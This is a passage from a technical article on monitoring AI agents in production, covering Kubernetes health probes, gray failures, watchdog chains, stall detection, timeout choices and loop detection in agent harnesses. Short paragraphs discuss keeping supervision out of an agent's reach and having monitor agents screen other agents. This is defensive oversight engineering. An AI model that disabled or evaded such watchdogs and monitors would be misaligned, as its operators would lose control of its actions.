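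The restart delay returns to its starting value once a container has run for ten minutes without trouble. This suits a web server, which tends to fail at startup if its configuration is wrong. But an agent's harness may run out of memory after eleven minutes because the history of the run has grown too long. The container would then restart about 130 times a day without the delay growing, and each restart could incur charges for the same model calls. The delay only slows a crash loop, whereas an Erlang supervisor stops restarting a process after a set number of restarts.

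An agent that finishes its task also needs a different restart policy from a server. Under the default policy, Always, the kubelet restarts a container even when its program has ended successfully, so a finished agent would begin its task again. Under OnFailure, it restarts only containers that end with an error.

A newer option, in beta in version 1.36, lets a small companion container monitor the main program. When the companion detects a fault, it exits with a chosen code, and the kubelet restarts every container in the pod. The pod's storage survives, along with any files an agent saved there. But the restart skips the grace period and any cleanup commands, so an agent could lose a file it was still writing.

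### Probes that pass when the program is broken

A probe tests only the part of the program that answers it. In a typical web service, one thread answers health checks and others do the work, so the service can pass every probe while all its workers are stuck. A network probe succeeds if it can open a connection, even if the program closes it immediately.

Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* gives a simple example of a check that passes if it can read the file /tmp/healthy. The sample container deletes the file after 30 seconds to demonstrate a failure. A real program that created the file at startup and then hung would leave it in place and keep passing the check. It would be better for the main loop to keep updating the file and for the probe to check its age, which would make the file a heartbeat.

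Engineers who run large cloud services call such cases gray failures. Huang, Guo and colleagues described them in a 2017 workshop paper. Its examples include slow performance, random packet loss, unreliable disks and memory leaks (*Paper review. Gray Failure*, 2019). Li and Huang's later talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud, *Gray Failure* (2024), identifies the key feature as "differential observability", meaning that the system's failure detectors may not notice a problem that its users are already experiencing. Redundant machines then help little, because the system doesn't switch over to them.

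Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, examined 100 failures in which part of a process stopped working but the process stayed alive. They took 20 from each of five widely used programs, including the Cassandra database and the Apache web server. In 48 cases, some function was stuck while the process could still send heartbeats on time. Another 17 involved severe slowness, and 15 were silent errors such as lost or corrupted data. In 68 cases, the process could not recover without a restart or a repair. The median diagnosis took more than six days.

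These percentages show that serious damage can occur even while heartbeats remain regular. They do not measure how common partial failures are, because the study sampled critical bug reports and discarded every complete crash.

One of the incidents involved ZooKeeper, a program that other systems use to coordinate their work. A network fault blocked the leading server while it was holding a lock and sending a copy of its data to another machine. Because of the lock, requests to change data could not proceed. The server still answered "imok" to the standard health check "ruok", as the slides by Lou and colleagues show, and it still served read requests. Restarting it did not help because the problem soon returned, so even a liveness probe that detected this failure would have triggered a series of useless restarts.

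### Probes that fail when the program is healthy

Conversely, a probe with a short timeout can cause the kubelet to restart a program that is only overloaded. The program answers late, the kubelet treats the late answer as a failure, and the restart removes capacity when the service needs it. Suppose ten containers share a service's traffic and each runs at 95% of its capacity. If the kubelet restarts one, the other nine have to run at about 106%, so they answer late too and the restarts spread. Kubernetes' documentation warns of such cascading failures.

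Agents share a machine more often than a stream of requests, but the effect can be similar. If twenty agents start heavy compilations at once, their harnesses may all take more than a second to answer a probe. Restarting the harnesses ends twenty healthy runs and adds to the load, because each harness has to read its files and history again.

The Kubernetes documentation describes a common pattern for limiting this danger, in which the readiness and liveness probes use the same lightweight check, but more failures are allowed before the liveness probe triggers a restart. An overloaded container then stops receiving traffic well before the kubelet kills it. The liveness probe should also check only for faults that a restart can fix. If it checks whether the model service is reachable, an outage at the model provider will make the kubelet restart every agent in the fleet, although none of them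 is broken.

### Watchdogs that imitate real work

Lou and colleagues concluded that a useful check has to run the same kind of operations as the program itself, with real data. Their tool, OmegaGen, generates such checks from a program's source code. It first finds the loops that run for as long as the program does, then selects the operations in them that depend on the environment, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or contacting another machine. It discards nearly everything else, including calculations that ordinary testing should cover, and turns what remains into small checking routines.

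In the ZooKeeper example, the program writes each of its records to a snapshot, while the generated check performs a single write. The check runs alongside the main program in the same process, with a copy of the program's data, so a blocked write in the program is likely to block the check as well. If the check doesn't finish within four seconds, the watchdog reports a fault and where in the code it occurred.

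The checks must not interfere with the program's work, so OmegaGen redirects their file writes to a test file in the same directory. When the program reads data, the watchdog reuses the result instead of repeating the read. The researchers saw corrupted snapshots and crashes when they switched these protections off.

They then reproduced 22 real failures in six large systems and compared the generated watchdogs with four kinds of hand-written detector. The systems' built-in heartbeats could not detect failures of this type.

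| Detector | What it examines | Failures detected, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated watchdogs | Imitations of the program's own operations | 20 |
| Signal checker | Error logs and performance figures | 11 |
| Resource checker | Memory, disks and number of threads | 9 |
| Client checker | Replies that users of the program receive | 7 |
| Probe checker | Internal functions, called with made-up requests | 3 |

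The generated watchdogs took a median of 4.2 seconds to detect a failure. Under heavy load, up to 1.2% of their checks raised a false alarm, but repeating or confirming a failed check cut this to at most 0.07%. The probe checker never raised a false alarm, but it missed 19 of the 22 failures. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%.

The researchers chose the failures and wrote the competing detectors themselves, and eight of the 20 detections depended on rules they had added for particular systems. But the watchdogs also exposed an unknown bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper, which its developers confirmed and fixed. ZooKeeper's administration tool had shown the server as working while requests timed out.

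A harness could use the same approach. Every few minutes, a check could run a trivial command in the agent's sandbox, write and read a small file, and send a one-word request to the model service. This would detect a full disk, a frozen sandbox or an expired credential even if the harness still answered its probes. The check could not test the agent's decisions. OmegaGen has a similar limitation, and one of the two failures it missed was a retry loop in which a job scheduler kept assigning an application to a machine whose address it could not find.

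### Health checks and agents

Steinder and Franke argue that such health checks do not fit agents. A probe reduces health to yes or no, and a web response with the success code 200 counts as yes whatever it contains. An agent with a hopeless plan, an outdated memory or a false report of success can still return that code. They add that Kubernetes compares a system's actual state with one the administrator defined in advance, such as "three copies running", but nobody can define the end state of an open-ended task that precisely. They list failure detection among the problems that need new formal theory.

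The contrast with ordinary software is weaker than they suggest, because programs returned wrong answers with a success code long before agents did. In one of the partial failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the Apache web server answered requests for a script with an image, and a probe that checked only the response code would have accepted the response. Silent errors made up 15 of the 100 partial failures in that study, while 72 of the 95 failed agent runs in the study by Wang and colleagues ended in a wrong output. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make it plausible that probes miss a larger share of failures in agents than in ordinary software.

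Gosmar and colleagues agree that a binary check is too coarse, but for a more practical reason. An agent may be waiting for a person's approval, or have hit its model provider's rate limit, while its process is healthy. A probe cannot represent these conditions, and a restart would not improve them. They still consider existing health checks appropriate for the processes that host agents. Steinder and Franke also accept this, writing that Kubernetes can run agent containers perfectly well.

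The two positions are compatible. A harness, its sandbox and its tool servers are ordinary programs, and a restart can fix many of their faults. A liveness probe on the harness is therefore worth having, but it doesn't show whether the agent is making progress, which requires a separate signal.

### Who watches the watcher

The kubelet can hang like any other program, and its containers then go unchecked. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Systemd Watchdog* explains how systemd can monitor the kubelet. In the sample configuration, the kubelet reports to systemd every 15 seconds. If 30 seconds pass without a report, systemd kills it and restarts it 10 seconds later. The containers keep running in the meantime, so restarting a healthy kubelet by mistake does little harm.

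Systemd supervises the services, and a hardware timer can supervise systemd in turn. Poettering, one of systemd's original developers, explained this arrangement when he added support for it. Systemd wakes up at half the configured interval and restarts the timer. If systemd hangs, the timer runs out and the machine resets.

Each watcher in this chain is simpler than the one before it, so it has fewer ways to fail. The kubelet manages containers, storage and networks, while the hardware timer only counts down. The timer also has the least information, since it cannot detect a stuck agent or even a stuck kubelet as long as systemd keeps resetting it. Every link therefore has to work, and administrators have to connect them. The kubelet's watchdog needs a time limit in its configuration, and Poettering left the hardware timer off by default during normal operation to avoid disrupting separate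 programs that were already resetting it.

Dell's *Using Systemd for Automated System Recovery* points out that a separate program dedicated to feeding the watchdog timer could lock up while the rest of the machine was working, and the timer would then reset a healthy server. When systemd feeds the timer instead, a reset is much more likely to be necessary. On Dell's servers, the timer can be in a separate management controller, which can also save a screenshot of the frozen system.

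A timer inside a machine cannot help if the machine loses power or its network connection, so another machine has to detect the failure. In Kubernetes, the central control software marks the pods on a failed machine for removal after a timeout, and a controller can create replacements on other machines. If only the network connection failed, the old agents may still be running.

The chain also has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the restart script that one of Carlini's agents accidentally killed. Systemd on the same machine is safer only if the agent lacks the rights to stop it. A kubelet outside the agent's container, or a controller on another machine, is safer still.

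In some systems, agents monitor other agents, for example by screening their messages. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that these monitors send heartbeats too. If a monitor goes silent or stalls, a coordinator should treat the gap as an incident and could, for example, reduce the permissions of the agents left unmonitored until another monitor takes over.

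## Telling a stalled run from a slow one

Heartbeats and probes can show that a harness is running, but the agent inside it may be waiting for a reply that will never come. To detect this, an observer needs a progress signal, which is evidence that the work is advancing. Healthy agents can go a long time without producing one, so the observer also has to decide how long to wait before treating a run as stalled.

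### Why healthy agents go quiet

A single model call can last longer than many watchdogs allow. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)*, a user reported research jobs that stayed "in progress" indefinitely. Support replied that most complex tasks take about 20 minutes, with a limit of 60, and that a job may send nothing before its final result unless the developer turns on summaries of the model's reasoning. Without those summaries, the developer may be unable to tell a slow job from a stalled one for up to an hour.

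A request can also wait before any model starts on it, because harnesses usually pause and try again when a provider refuses requests or returns errors. *Debugging Stuck Evaluations*, a guide from METR, an organization that tests AI models, includes a sample log message in which attempt 45 of 50 has failed and the next will follow in 1,800 seconds. Forty-five pauses of that length would total more than 22 hours. But retries alone don't show that a run is lost. The same guide includes a log entry from a task that completed all 12 of its steps with 5,710 retries.

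An agent can also be quiet during a long build, or while it waits for sub-agents or a person's approval. Anthropic's *Agent view*, a screen that shows a user's background sessions in Claude Code, lists sessions that need input separately from those that are working, so at least a wait for a person does not look like a hang.

Sometimes the agent is working normally and only its messages have stopped arriving. In July 2026, a developer running agents through the coding product Cursor found that a shell command to list some files never returned a result, although it took about a millisecond by hand. The developer's watchdog cancelled the run after 600 seconds of silence. The stall was one of four in nine hours. In the forum thread *Local agent shell tool call hangs indefinitely*, Cursor's staff explained that the commands had succeeded and the agent had finished its turn on Cursor's servers,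 but the last events had not reached the developer. The watchdog had therefore cancelled finished work that the developer had already paid for. The staff traced the stalls to network connections that the cloud provider apparently dropped after four idle minutes.

Gosmar and colleagues point out that a program watching only the messages between agents can tell whose turn it is to speak, but not why that agent is silent. The agent may be stuck, or it may be waiting for a slow model or tool. Telling these cases apart requires information from the harness or from the effects of the agent's work.

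### What different signals show

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The process exists | The program has not exited | Every hang and retry loop |
| The log grows | Some part of the harness is writing | Quiet tool calls; logs full of retry messages |
| Tokens arrive | The model service is producing a reply | Tool calls, during which nothing arrives; text that leads nowhere |
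| A step completes | A model or tool call has returned | Progress within a long step; steps that only repeat earlier ones |
| An external result changes | Files, test results or records differ from before | Reading and planning; changes that make things worse |

The signals lower in the table are harder to produce without real progress, but they arrive less often, so an observer has to wait longer before their absence suggests a stall.

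Checking that the process exists detects little besides crashes. In the Cursor case, the helper process on the developer's machine responded immediately to every control request, even after the run had produced no events for ten minutes.

Bernstein, a tool that launches command-line coding agents, uses *ProgressWatch* to check every 30 seconds whether an agent's session log has changed. It reports a stall after 120 seconds without a change and recommends a forced kill after 300. A test suite that runs for six minutes without writing to the log could therefore trigger a kill recommendation. If a stalled agent keeps logging retry messages, the check misses the stall because the log is still changing. So far the check works only for Claude Code. For other agents, Bernstein detects only that a process has exited.

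Some output has nothing to do with the work. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps, can show a "typing" notice while an agent is busy. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*, these notices do not count as progress, so they cannot hide the fact that a model is producing no output.

Arriving tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one after another, show that the model service is working. According to Anthropic's release notes, a Claude Code sub-agent whose stream stalls now fails with a clear error after ten minutes instead of hanging silently. But some providers send a reply only when it is complete. OpenClaw therefore first labels a silent model call "long-running". It changes the label to "stalled" only when the call is old enough for OpenClaw to abort, by default at least five minutes.

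A successfully completed step is better evidence. METR suggests looking at the last 50 model calls of a quiet evaluation. If failures alternate with successes, the retries are working and the run is progressing, but an unbroken series of failures means it is stuck. METR's software also records when each action begins and ends, so an action that has begun but not ended shows where the run is waiting.

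Changes outside the agent, such as edited files, can show that it is working when its status display doesn't. In *Sub-agents stuck on "Starting up", with interminent backend progress status*, a Cursor user described sub-agents whose status read "Starting up" indefinitely. Some did nothing, and Cursor cancelled them after about 256 seconds. Others spent many minutes editing files and running commands with the same status, and the user could tell them apart only by looking at the files on disk. A lack of changes is weaker evidence that an agent has stalled, since it may read documents for an hour before it edits anything.

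### Where the signal has to come from

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program sending it is still running. Temporal, an engine for running long workflows, divides them into activities and can require each activity to send heartbeats. In *Random Activity Timeouts*, a discussion on Temporal's forum, a developer had an activity that made a single blocking call of unpredictable length, with a hard limit of one hour. The activity's code could not send heartbeats during the call. The reply was that the only option was to send them from a different thread, although Temporal usually recommends against this because it does not detect a stuck main thread. Temporal then detects quickly if the machine dies, but a hang in the call can go undetected until the hour is up.

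A blocking call can also stop a healthy activity's heartbeats. In another discussion thread, *Best way to handle status check using activity*, a program was still printing status messages 11 minutes after Temporal had received its last heartbeat, and Temporal had already timed it out. The program used Python's asynchronous functions, which take turns on one thread, so a function that blocks that thread also blocks the code that delivers the heartbeats.

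It is better for the work itself to produce the signal where possible. In an example from Temporal's *Long-Running Activity*, an activity that processes a large file sends a heartbeat with the current line number after every 100 lines, so each heartbeat shows that another 100 lines are finished. Sentry's *App hangs* applies the same principle to ordinary apps. The developer sends heartbeats from the thread they want to monitor, typically the one that handles the screen, and a separate watchdog thread reports when that thread stops making progress.

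### Scheduled runs and missed check-ins

When a program sends a signal matters too. One small installation ran four agents on a schedule, totalling 24 runs a day. In late October 2026, its model provider began rejecting requests because the account had reached a usage cap. According to the operator's log, 182 runs failed over nine days without an alert.

The scheduler started every run on time, so a heartbeat at the start of each run would have looked healthy. A rejected run failed about four seconds after it started. The agents normally emailed reports, but nobody noticed that the emails had stopped. The outage was discovered only when the provider accepted requests again and the next run checked the scheduler's records.

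A missed check-in alert catches this kind of failure. Each run sends a short message when it finishes its work, and a service on another machine alerts a person if the message doesn't arrive on time. If an hourly run normally takes ten minutes, the service might wait until half an hour after the scheduled start before sending the alert. The run must send its message only if the work succeeded. A script that sent it at the end regardless of errors would have checked in 182 times during the outage.

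The operator chose a simpler check, a script that reads the scheduler's records every hour and sends an email after three failures within three hours. A test against the old records showed that it would have sent the email about four hours after the first failure. The script runs on the same machine as the agents, so it cannot send an alert if that machine goes down.

### Separate deadlines for crashes and stalls

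If the thread that does the work also sends the heartbeats, one deadline has to cover both crashes and slow steps. Apache Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, had this problem. Its consumers, the programs that read the messages, divide them among themselves. Kafka's *KIP-62* explains that each consumer originally sent heartbeats from the thread that processed its messages, so a stall in the work also stopped the heartbeats.

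But a consumer with a large batch could miss the deadline, which was 30 seconds by default. Kafka then gave that consumer's share of the messages to another consumer, and some of the work had to start again. A consumer whose batches always took too long made no progress. If a user raised the deadline to ten minutes to allow for the slowest batch, Kafka also took ten minutes to notice a crash.

The developers solved this with two deadlines. A background thread sends the heartbeats, and the proposal suggested treating a consumer as crashed after 10 seconds without one. The main thread has five minutes to finish a batch and ask for more messages. If it takes longer, the background thread stops the heartbeats and reports that the consumer is leaving the group. The developers also considered giving users a function to signal that their program was alive, but rejected it partly because they expected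 most users to call it in a loop from a separate thread, which would not have shown whether the work was progressing.

The Agent Status Protocol takes a similar approach for agents, with a step counter. An agent that opts in declares a stall time when it registers and then includes the counter in every heartbeat. It increases the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. The server marks the agent as stalled if the counter has not risen for the declared time and at least one of the agent's tasks is working or retrying. A task does not trigger the rule if it is waiting by design, either in a queue or for user input, a person's approval or another agent's result.

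Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and declares a stall time of 600 seconds. It starts a tool call at noon, just as its counter reaches 1,742. The heartbeats continue with the same number, and the server marks the agent as stalled at 12:10. If the tool returns at 12:14, the next heartbeat carries 1,743 and the server clears the stalled status. If the agent had been waiting for approval instead, the server would not have marked it as stalled, however long it waited.

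Heartbeats may also carry an activity label, such as "model-call", "tool-call" or "waiting-peer". The label lets an operator see what a long wait is for, but it does not change the agent's state.

The stall time has to be longer than the agent's longest normal step. An agent that sometimes compiles for three hours needs a stall time of more than three hours, unless the build reports its own progress. The counter is kept per agent, not per task, so if an agent works on two tasks at once, progress on one hides a hang in the other. To catch such hangs, the protocol offers an optional maximum duration for each task, after which the server may mark the task as timed out.

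The exemptions are a larger weakness, because they depend on the agent's own account of what it is waiting for. The agent in the study by Wang and colleagues that waited for Alex Turner could have reported its task as waiting for input, although its question had gone to somebody else. A delegated task is exempt even if the sub-agent has died. Every wait therefore needs a time limit or a check. In OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*, a tool that asks the user a question gets that question's time limit plus 30 seconds, while an ordinary tool gets 90 seconds in total by default.

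### When a lead agent waits for its helpers

A watchdog can easily kill a lead agent by mistake when the lead has delegated all its work. TeaParty runs teams of coding agents, and its *Bidirectional Heartbeat Liveness* describes such a case. A lead had started background agents and printed nothing while it waited for their results. The watchdog treated output from the lead's process as the only sign of progress, so it killed the lead and every process beneath it, including agents that were still working.

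The developers first extended the limit to two hours whenever helper agents were running in the background. This gave the helpers more time, but the watchdog still could not detect a hung helper, and if the lead agent died, its helpers kept running without it.

The design note proposes a replacement, which the developers have not yet built. The program that runs each agent updates a heartbeat file every 30 seconds, and each lead keeps a list of the helpers it has started. Every 30 seconds, the lead's watchdog looks for these signs of activity in order:

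1. an unfinished tool call that began within the last 120 seconds;
2. an event from the lead within the last 120 seconds;
3. an event from a helper within the last 120 seconds;
4. a helper's heartbeat file that is still up to date.

Any one of these is enough for the watchdog to leave the team alone. If it finds none, it kills only the helpers whose heartbeats are more than 300 seconds old, and it treats the lead as stalled only if nothing else remains alive. In a team with several levels, each agent monitors only the helpers it started. The helpers also monitor their lead. If the lead has died, a helper gets up to 60 seconds to finish, then saves its files and stops.

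The design uses a separate watchdog to track each helper's progress, since the heartbeat files do not cover it. The 120-second limit on tool calls also looks too short. If a lead with no helpers ran a silent ten-minute compilation, it would fail all four checks, so the design could repeat the original mistake in a different setting. A separate limit for each type of tool would reduce this risk.

### How long to wait

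The right limit depends on how often steps hang and how long healthy steps last. Let q be the share of an agent's steps that hang, and let S(t) be the share of healthy steps that last longer than t. After a silence of length t, all the hung steps are still silent, but only a share S(t) of the healthy ones are. The probability that a silent run has stalled is therefore

P(stalled | silent for t) = q / (q + (1 − q) S(t)).

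Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of steps hang and that the durations of healthy steps follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 seconds and a sigma (the standard deviation of the log durations) of 1.2. Most healthy steps are then short, but a few are very long.

| Silence | Healthy steps still running | Probability of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 28% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 2.8% | 27% |
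| 10 minutes | 0.6% | 62% |
| 30 minutes | 0.03% | 97% |

Out of 10,000 steps, 100 hang and 9,900 are healthy. About 272 of the healthy steps are still running after five minutes, so only 100 of the 372 silent steps have hung. If a watchdog killed every run after five minutes of silence, nearly three-quarters of the runs it killed would be healthy. It would have a 94% chance of killing a run of 100 healthy steps, if their durations are independent. With a 30-minute limit, that chance falls to 3%.

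One limit for all steps is still a poor choice. In this model, the probability of a stall reaches 97% when the silence is 60 times the median duration. With the same spread, that is one minute for a file read with a median of one second and ten hours for a build with a median of ten minutes. The harness starts each step, so it can set a separate limit for each kind.

The estimate also depends on q, which few teams know. If only 0.1% of steps hang, the probability that a run silent for 30 minutes has stalled drops from 97% to 76%. A team can estimate S(t) from its own logs, but an existing watchdog distorts them. If the watchdog has always killed steps at five minutes, the logs contain no healthy step longer than that, so the limit will seem safe even if it has killed healthy steps.

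The probability alone does not determine when to act, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let L be the loss from killing a healthy run, and W the cost of leaving a dead one until the next check. If P is the probability of a stall, killing the run costs (1 − P) × L on average, and waiting costs P × W. Killing is cheaper when

P > L / (L + W).

This rule assumes that the next check will show whether the run has stalled. If a healthy run could still be silent at that check, waiting is less useful, and it makes sense to act somewhat earlier.

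### Responses short of killing the run

A milder response has a smaller L, so a watchdog can use it sooner. Suppose a dead run wastes $2 between checks and step durations are as in the table above.

| Response | Loss if the run is healthy | Required probability of a stall | Silence before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the current step | $0.50 | 20% | 4 minutes |
| Kill a run with a recent saved state | $10 | 83% | 16 minutes |
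| Kill a run with no saved state | $200 | 99% | 43 minutes |

A **probe** uses almost no resources, so it should come first. Cursor's staff advised the developer to keep the watchdog, but to fetch the state of a silent run or try to resume it before cancelling it. METR's guide recommends a stack trace, which lists the functions the program is executing and shows where it is blocked. If the developer's watchdog had fetched the run's state after ten minutes, it might have recovered the finished work.

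A **warning** gives a person or an orchestrator time to check a run before it is killed. Bernstein reports a stall three minutes before it recommends a kill. OpenClaw only observes a stalled run at first, and by default aborts it after at least five minutes without progress.

**Interrupting the step** ends one tool call or model call without ending the run. When an ordinary tool exceeds its time limit, OpenClaw aborts it where possible and returns a failed result to the model. The model keeps its context and can try something else on its next turn. This works only while the harness is running, and the tool may continue in the background after the harness stops waiting for it.

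A harness can interrupt a model call in much the same way. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes Think, a framework for chat agents. If a model's stream stalls, Think can abort it, save the partial reply and schedule a continuation. By default, it stops retrying after ten attempts or five minutes without progress, and any progress resets both limits.

**Killing the run** is the last resort, and the two frameworks differ on when to do it. Think has no limit on total duration, so a turn can continue as long as it makes progress. For agents that run on OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw instead limits each attempt to 48 hours by default, whether or not it makes progress. It has dropped idle timeouts for these agents on the grounds that silence does not prove a turn has finished. Codex itself monitors the model's stream, but a hang it misses could last two days.

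A harness can use both a short limit on time without progress and a long limit on total time. Without the limit on total time, an agent that keeps producing text or calling tools could run indefinitely. Cloudflare offers an optional cap on output for such cases, but it is off by default.

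## Detecting an agent that is busy but getting nowhere

A step counter rises whenever a tool call returns, even if the call achieved nothing, so an agent in a retry loop can look healthy for hours. Chen and colleagues describe a typical case in their study of 255 bug reports. In issue 5629 of Gemini CLI, a user asked the agent to edit a file. The passage the agent tried to replace did not exactly match any text in the file, so the editing tool returned an error saying it had found "0 occurrences". The agent reread the file and tried another edit with the same fault. This cycle continued until the session reached its iteration limit or the user closed it.

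A step counter would have kept rising even though the file on disk never changed. The failed attempts also stayed in the agent's context, where they could affect its later work.

### How a repetition detector works

A harness handles every tool call, so it can compare each call with earlier ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that its developers added after agents kept trying to read files that did not exist. It works in four steps:

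1. The harness takes the tool's name and arguments and computes a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input.
2. It adds the hash to a list of the 20 most recent calls.
3. It counts how often that hash appears in the list.
4. If the count reaches a threshold, the harness responds. This detector catches a loop within three repetitions.

Some detectors count only identical calls in a row. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, used a harness that sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row. In issue 5629, a read came between every two edits, so this count would never have risen above one. If each read and each edit was the same as the one before, the two ways of counting compare as follows:

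| Call | Action | Identical calls in a row | Matches in the last 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Edit, which fails | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Read the file | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Edit, which fails | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Read the file | 1 | 3 |

With a threshold of three, the detector with a window responds at the fifth call. It would respond then even if the agent reworded each edit, because the reads would still match.

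Agents that control a screen get stuck in the same way. *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents in materials science software, includes a run in which the agent had to open a file through an import dialog. The agent kept clicking back and forth between two neighboring entries until it ran out of steps, with the dialog still open.

Counting identical calls in a row is enough to detect the simplest loops, which can be very long. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, the GLM-5 model made 137 identical calls to a messaging tool, and each failed with the same error about a missing recipient. A limit of eight would have prevented 129 of them. In a 179-step run by Claude Opus 4.6, steps 152 to 178 were empty terminal commands.

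A detector can also be too eager. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that reports a loop as soon as any two calls within a window of W steps have the same hash:

loop detected if hash(action i) = hash(action j) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W.

With W = 2, this would catch issue 5629 at the third call. It would also flag an agent that reads a file, edits it successfully, and reads it again to check the result.

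### What current harnesses do

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent harnesses in July 2026. The harnesses differ widely in how they treat repetition:

| Harness | What it looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Five patterns of repetition | Marks the agent as stuck |
| Gemini CLI | Five identical tool calls or ten identical chunks of text; a model also checks for loops after 30 turns | Stops the loop |
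| Hermes | Identical failing calls | Warns after two; can stop after eight, but this is off by default |
| OpenCode | Three identical calls in a row | Asks the user for permission to continue |
| Codex | Nothing | |
| Claude Code (March 2026 source) | Nothing | |
| Pi | Nothing, by design | |

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has the most varied set of rules. It checks for an action that keeps producing the same result, an action that keeps failing, a series of messages without action, alternating actions, and repeated errors about a full context window. The rule for alternating actions is the one that fits issue 5629 and the import dialog.

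Agent tools differ in who decides that a run is stuck. Hermes, from Nous Research, adds warnings to the tool results and by default leaves the model to correct itself. OpenCode leaves the decision to the user. This protects healthy runs from false alarms, but if nobody is watching, the agent may wait all night for an answer, though waiting costs less than continuing to loop.

For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had only a source snapshot from March 2026, so later versions may contain a detector.

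### Repetition in healthy runs

An agent that checks on a build once a minute repeats the same call on purpose, but a detector that looks only for repeated calls can mistake this for a loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids many such false alarms by counting a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same result as before. If the build's status changes from 40% to 55%, the second check is not a loop.

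This definition has two weak points. If the status command prints only "running", every check after the first counts as a loop. A harness could avoid this with a tool that returns only when the build ends, so the agent has no reason to poll. If a tool's output includes the current time, no two results match, so the detector misses a real loop. The harness could avoid this by removing times and similar details before it compares results.

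Even a repeated error is often part of normal work, since programmers run a failing test many times before they fix the fault. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on 60 programming tasks, of which 50 succeeded. In 45 runs, the agent received an error whose first line matched that of an earlier error. An alarm at the first such match would have caught 9 of the 10 failures, but it would also have gone off in 36 runs that later succeeded. A harness that killed a run at every alarm would have cut successes from 50 to 14.

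Exact repeats are a better sign of failure, though still a weak one. Chen, Singh and colleagues compared runs with at least one loop to runs with none. Averaged over six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of the looping runs failed, against 33.4% of the others. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 48% against 12%, but slightly more than half of its looping runs still succeeded. Part of the gap may be due to hard tasks causing both loops and failures. Both sets of results support a mild first response, such as a reminder to the agent.

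### Loops that change their wording

A hash changes completely if the agent alters a single character, so a detector that compares hashes finds only exact repeats. If the agent in issue 5629 had read a different range of lines each time and reworded each edit, no two calls would have matched. Chen and colleagues note that loops are easy to detect when an agent repeats an action word for word, but can be hard when it repeats the same idea in a different form.

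One remedy is to compare the errors instead of the calls. However the agent rewords its edit, the tool keeps replying that it found no match. Li and colleagues use such repeated errors in a controller for coding agents, but because they are so common in healthy runs, an error pattern only triggers a closer look. The controller works in stages:

1. After each tool call, simple rules look for repeated errors, a high density of errors, or an unusually long run. This needs no model call.
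2. If a rule fires, a language model reads a short digest of recent commands, edited files and errors, and judges whether the agent is stuck or making slow progress.
3. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller sends the agent a summary of its recent actions and asks it to try a different approach.
4. If the pattern returns and the model again judges the agent to be stuck, the controller ends the run.

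If the model is unsure, the run continues. The controller can overrule the model only when a run is both far longer than normal and showing repeated errors, dense errors and constant re-editing.

Li and colleagues tested this loop guard alone on 277 programming tasks, three times each, with two models in Claude Code. It cut costs by 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus, so it is unclear whether the guard helps or harms the work. Removing unused tools from the agent's context saved roughly two to three times as much money.

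A model can also check the agent at regular intervals, without waiting for a rule to fire. In *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, reviewed its own recent steps after every second step and offered guidance if it seemed to be looping or drifting. This reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks that tend to cause loops and added about 11% to the computation. On more structured tasks, such as choosing a database, the effect was neutral or harmful. The study covered only six tasks, with three runs per condition, but it supports using a rule that needs little computation to decide when the model's check is worthwhile.

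### What happens after a loop is found

A short message to the agent is sometimes enough to end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that runs genetic sequencing analyses with open models. Its model often failed to detect that a task was finished and kept repeating a tool call. When the harness detected this and prompted the model to write a summary, the loop ended in 12 of 14 cases. The other two ran until they reached the call limit. These loops were easy to break because the work was already done, whereas the agent in issue 5629 would have needed a different way to make the edit.

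Blocking repeated calls appears to help less. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a harness that refused any exact repeat and returned the earlier result instead. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks that require many tool calls. The success rate was 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it. With or without the blocker, the model proposed a call it had already made in about 70% of tasks.

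Chen, Singh and colleagues then trained the model to avoid loops, which lowered the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than 5, but the success rate rose only to 25.9%. For this model, loops seem to result mostly from tasks it could not solve, so stopping them early saves money without making the agent more capable. Larger models benefited more. The same training raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%.

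The experiments also suggest that the way a harness shortens a long history can contribute to looping. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized everything beyond about 4,000 tokens. In a more direct test, the researchers took 300 histories and either kept or deleted the record of the latest tool call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record present and 48.8% with it missing.

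Agents on long runs go through many such summaries, so they may be more likely to loop than short tests suggest. Better summaries only partly fix this. Summaries that listed every past action still led to loops in more than half of the tasks, and in a quarter of all runs the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

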